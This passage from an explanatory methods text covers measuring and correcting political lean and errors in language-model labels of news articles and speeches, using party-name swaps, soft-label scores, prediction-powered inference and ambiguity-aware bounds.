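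Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the codebook. Some codebooks allow readers to use what they know about a party, and an "objective" immigration policy may well mean something stricter when the Freedom Party promises it. If the codebook limits labels to what the text states, a label that changes with the party's name is an error.

Under the housing codebook, labels depend only on the text. When the researcher swaps the party names in the remaining 155 articles, the model changes its label on 18 of the 45 it got wrong and on none of the other 110. Party names therefore explain some of the errors, but not the model's choices on the articles with two defensible labels. The swap is a useful test only if the article stays believable. If the swap attributes a party's best-known policy to its opponent, the model may be reacting to that mismatch.

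### Counting what remains by direction

On the 110 articles with two defensible labels, the model's answer is to the left of the original label 85 times and to the right 25 times. The researcher would leave out this imbalance by reporting only that the model is wrong on 4.5% of articles instead of 22%. The imbalance doesn't appear in the 45 errors either, since 23 are to the left of the label and 22 to the right.

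If each of these departures were equally likely to go either way, about 55 would go left, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{110 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 5.2.$$

The observed 85 is nearly six standard deviations above 55, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 85 answers together lean toward one side, even though each is defensible on its own.

The equal-chance assumption needs checking, because an article labelled "right" can only move left. If most of the 110 had that label, even random departures would mostly go left. Articles labelled "centre" can move either way, so they give a fairer test. Suppose 80 of the 110 have that label, and the model moved 62 of them left and 18 right. By chance, we would expect 40 to move left, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the lean remains. The calculation also assumes that the articles are independent, so ten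 newspapers' versions of the same agency report shouldn't count as ten pieces of evidence.

### Do the labels lean instead?

A signed count shows that the model is to the left of the labels, but the count would look the same if the model were in the middle and the labels leaned right. The labels may well lean if the original annotators came mostly from one political group, or if they saw party names and reacted to them as the coders of the Austrian manifestos did.

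To check, the researcher needs to know how the balanced panel would label the whole collection. For example, if left is scored as −1, centre as 0 and right as +1, the original labels might average −0.10 and the model's −0.16. A panel average of −0.11 would then mean that most of the gap comes from the model's lean, while −0.15 would mean that most of it comes from the original labels. These two averages are so close that the panel would have to label most of the 1,000 articles for the researcher to tell them apart.

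Asking only about the 110 articles would bias the check, though it would take less work. Most of them are in the group because the model chose a label further left than the original and some of the panel agreed. People will tend to choose labels further left than the originals for such articles, even if the original labels are fair overall.

A researcher can build the panel with equal numbers from the left and the right or match it to the population, and the two methods give different midpoints. The researcher should report which method they used, since a small lean may appear with one but not the other.

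### Scoring a model against the whole panel

Where two labels are defensible, a researcher can avoid choosing between them by comparing the model's probabilities with the panel's soft label. One common score is cross-entropy,

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

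$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose half the panel calls an article "left" and half calls it "centre":

| Model's probabilities (left, centre) | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Extra probability on "left" |
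|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.07 | +0.3 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1.32 | 0.07 | −0.3 |
| 0, 1 | infinite | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Cross-entropy becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that someone gave, while the divergence stays finite. Neither score distinguishes the second model from the third, although the two models lean in opposite directions. The last column does distinguish them, and its average over many articles is a signed count for soft labels.

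Some models give a label but no probabilities. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had each model label each text 40 times and used the share of answers for each label in place of probabilities. The average divergence between four models and human annotators was 0.45 to 0.59, and it was largest on the texts that divided people most. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, had the model state its confidence and compared that with the share of annotators who chose each label. If a model labels a text "left" with confidence 0.8 and half the annotators chose "left", the model is off by 0.3.

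These scores require more annotators than most datasets have. Three people drawn from an evenly divided public can't split evenly, so a model that correctly answers 0.5 and 0.5 would have an average divergence of about 0.09 from their labels, which is worse than the 0.07 of the tilted models in the table.

Soft labels can also improve training. Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Diversity*, trained small language models to detect the stance of web pages on controversial topics. When they used cross-entropy against soft labels instead of majority labels, the better model's F1 score rose from 0.57 to 0.62 and its average confidence fell. The gain is uncertain because the test set had only 139 pages, but it suggests that a model can learn from the minority's labels without getting worse at predicting the majority's.

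### Would another model have changed the conclusion?

Researchers often care less about single labels than about a claim based on all of them, such as that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often conclusions about such claims depend on the labelling model. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 claims using the human labels and each model's labels.

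The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant effect for 26% of the claims that had none in the human labels. Among claims that did have a significant effect in the human labels, 32% no longer had one with GPT-4o's labels, and 4% had one in the opposite direction. Some models had error rates above 65% on some tasks, including one about political ideology.

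A researcher could nearly always get the result they wanted by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of claims with no effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore ask researchers to choose models and prompts before the analysis and to report every combination they tried.

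The 31% figure somewhat overstates the danger. It counts a conclusion as wrong if the p-value is 0.04 with the human labels and 0.06 with the model's, though the two results are almost the same, and errors were most common near the significance threshold. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and better labelling generally lowered the risk. But the figure may be too low for political questions, because the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct. Removing such texts from the housing articles would discard most of those that revealed the lean.

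### Correcting machine labels with human ones

If a researcher trusts the human coders, a small random sample of their labels can correct a large set of silver labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) - Y_i\right).$$

The left-hand sum is the model's average label $f$ over $N$ texts that nobody has coded. The right-hand sum is the model's average error on $n$ texts that also have a human label $Y_i$.

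Suppose a model calls 31% of 10,000 uncoded articles "left". On a random sample of 500 others, it calls 150 "left" and people call 120 "left", so it overcounts by 6 points. The corrected estimate is 31 − 6 = 25%. The interval around it is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ that of its labels. If the model and the people differ on 50 of the 500 articles, this comes to about 2.9 points either way. The 500 human labels alone would give 3.7 points, and matching the narrower interval without the model would take about 850 of them. With a bad enough model, the interval becomes wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight that reduces the model's influence when its predictions are poor.

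Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to regressions. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each text's label with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat{g}_i\right),$$

where $\hat{g}_i$ is a prediction of the human label, based on the machine label and other information. $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing it for coding. Say the prediction for an article is 0.8, a person would code it 0, and the researcher sends 5% of articles to people. If the article isn't chosen, its value is 0.8. If it is, its value is 0.8 + 20 × (0 − 0.8) = −15.2. Neither value makes sense as a label, but the average is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−15.2) = 0, the human label. The method works for any known probabilities above zero, so researchers can send more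 of the contested articles to people.

The correction matters even when a model is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, machine labels were 90% accurate, but intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time. On a real misinformation dataset, a model with 78% accuracy misestimated the share of misinformation by 9 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the correction removed that bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

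Baumann and colleagues found that these corrections greatly reduced false positives but missed more real effects, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and machine labels were simply mixed. On average, researchers with 1,000 human labels did best using only those labels. In theory, a well-tuned correction should do no worse than human labels alone, so small samples and inaccurate models probably explain part of the corrections' worse results.

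Both formulas treat $Y_i$ as correct. They estimate the result the coders would have reached if they had labelled every text. If the coders lean right, so will the estimate, and adding more of their labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. In the housing case, a researcher who used the original labels would count the 40 label errors and the 110 defensible alternatives as mistakes by the model and correct for them. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be sensitive to errors in the gold standard.

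The assumption is much safer when the goal is to measure what people think. If the question is how many residents support a rent cap, a resident's sincere answer is correct by definition. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes the same correction for surveys in which a model predicts people's answers.

### Estimating a total without one true label

Nakamura and colleagues propose "ambiguity-aware bounds" for texts that have no single right label. Let $A_i$ be 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't, and let $\hat{Y}_i$ be its label, 1 for "left" and 0 for anything else. The share of left-leaning texts, $\theta$, then lies between

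$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,A_i=0}\hat{Y}_i \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i:\,A_i=0}\hat{Y}_i + \sum_{i} A_i\Big).$$

The sums of labels cover only the unambiguous texts, so the lower bound counts every ambiguous text as 0 and the upper bound counts every one as 1. In the housing case, 200 articles are ambiguous, 110 among the disputed ones and about 90 among the rest. If 300 of the other 800 are labelled "left", the share lies between 300/1,000 and 500/1,000, or 0.30 and 0.50. This range is cautious, since some of the 200 articles could be read as centre or right, but not as left. More annotators would not narrow the range much, but a clearer codebook might.

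People can't check every text in a large collection for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as a first guess. They then correct that guess with a random sample that people have reviewed, much as prediction-powered inference corrects labels. The method still relies on human judgement, but reviewers only have to decide whether a second label is defensible, which is easier than deciding which label is right.

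The researchers applied the bounds to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They reviewed 200 passages from speeches and found 24 ambiguous. In one, the speaker called climate change a grave threat to humanity's survival but didn't suggest that the Security Council should act, which the study's definition also required. Using the models' labels directly, or correcting them with design-based supervised learning, gave much narrower ranges than the bounds did for the differences between groups of countries. But those methods assume that each passage has one right label, and Nakamura and colleagues found that other defensible labels could even reverse the sign of an estimated difference.

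The ends of such a range are less plausible than they look. One end makes the permanent members of the Security Council seem as keen as possible to treat climate change as a security issue, by coding their ambiguous passages mostly as "yes" and other countries' mostly as "no". Each label is defensible on its own, but a coder who produced that pattern would be applying a double standard. The possibility still deserves attention, because people and models in the Austrian experiment read the same sentence differently when the speaker's name changed. Removing the countries' names before anyone labels the speeches would make such a double standard much less likely.
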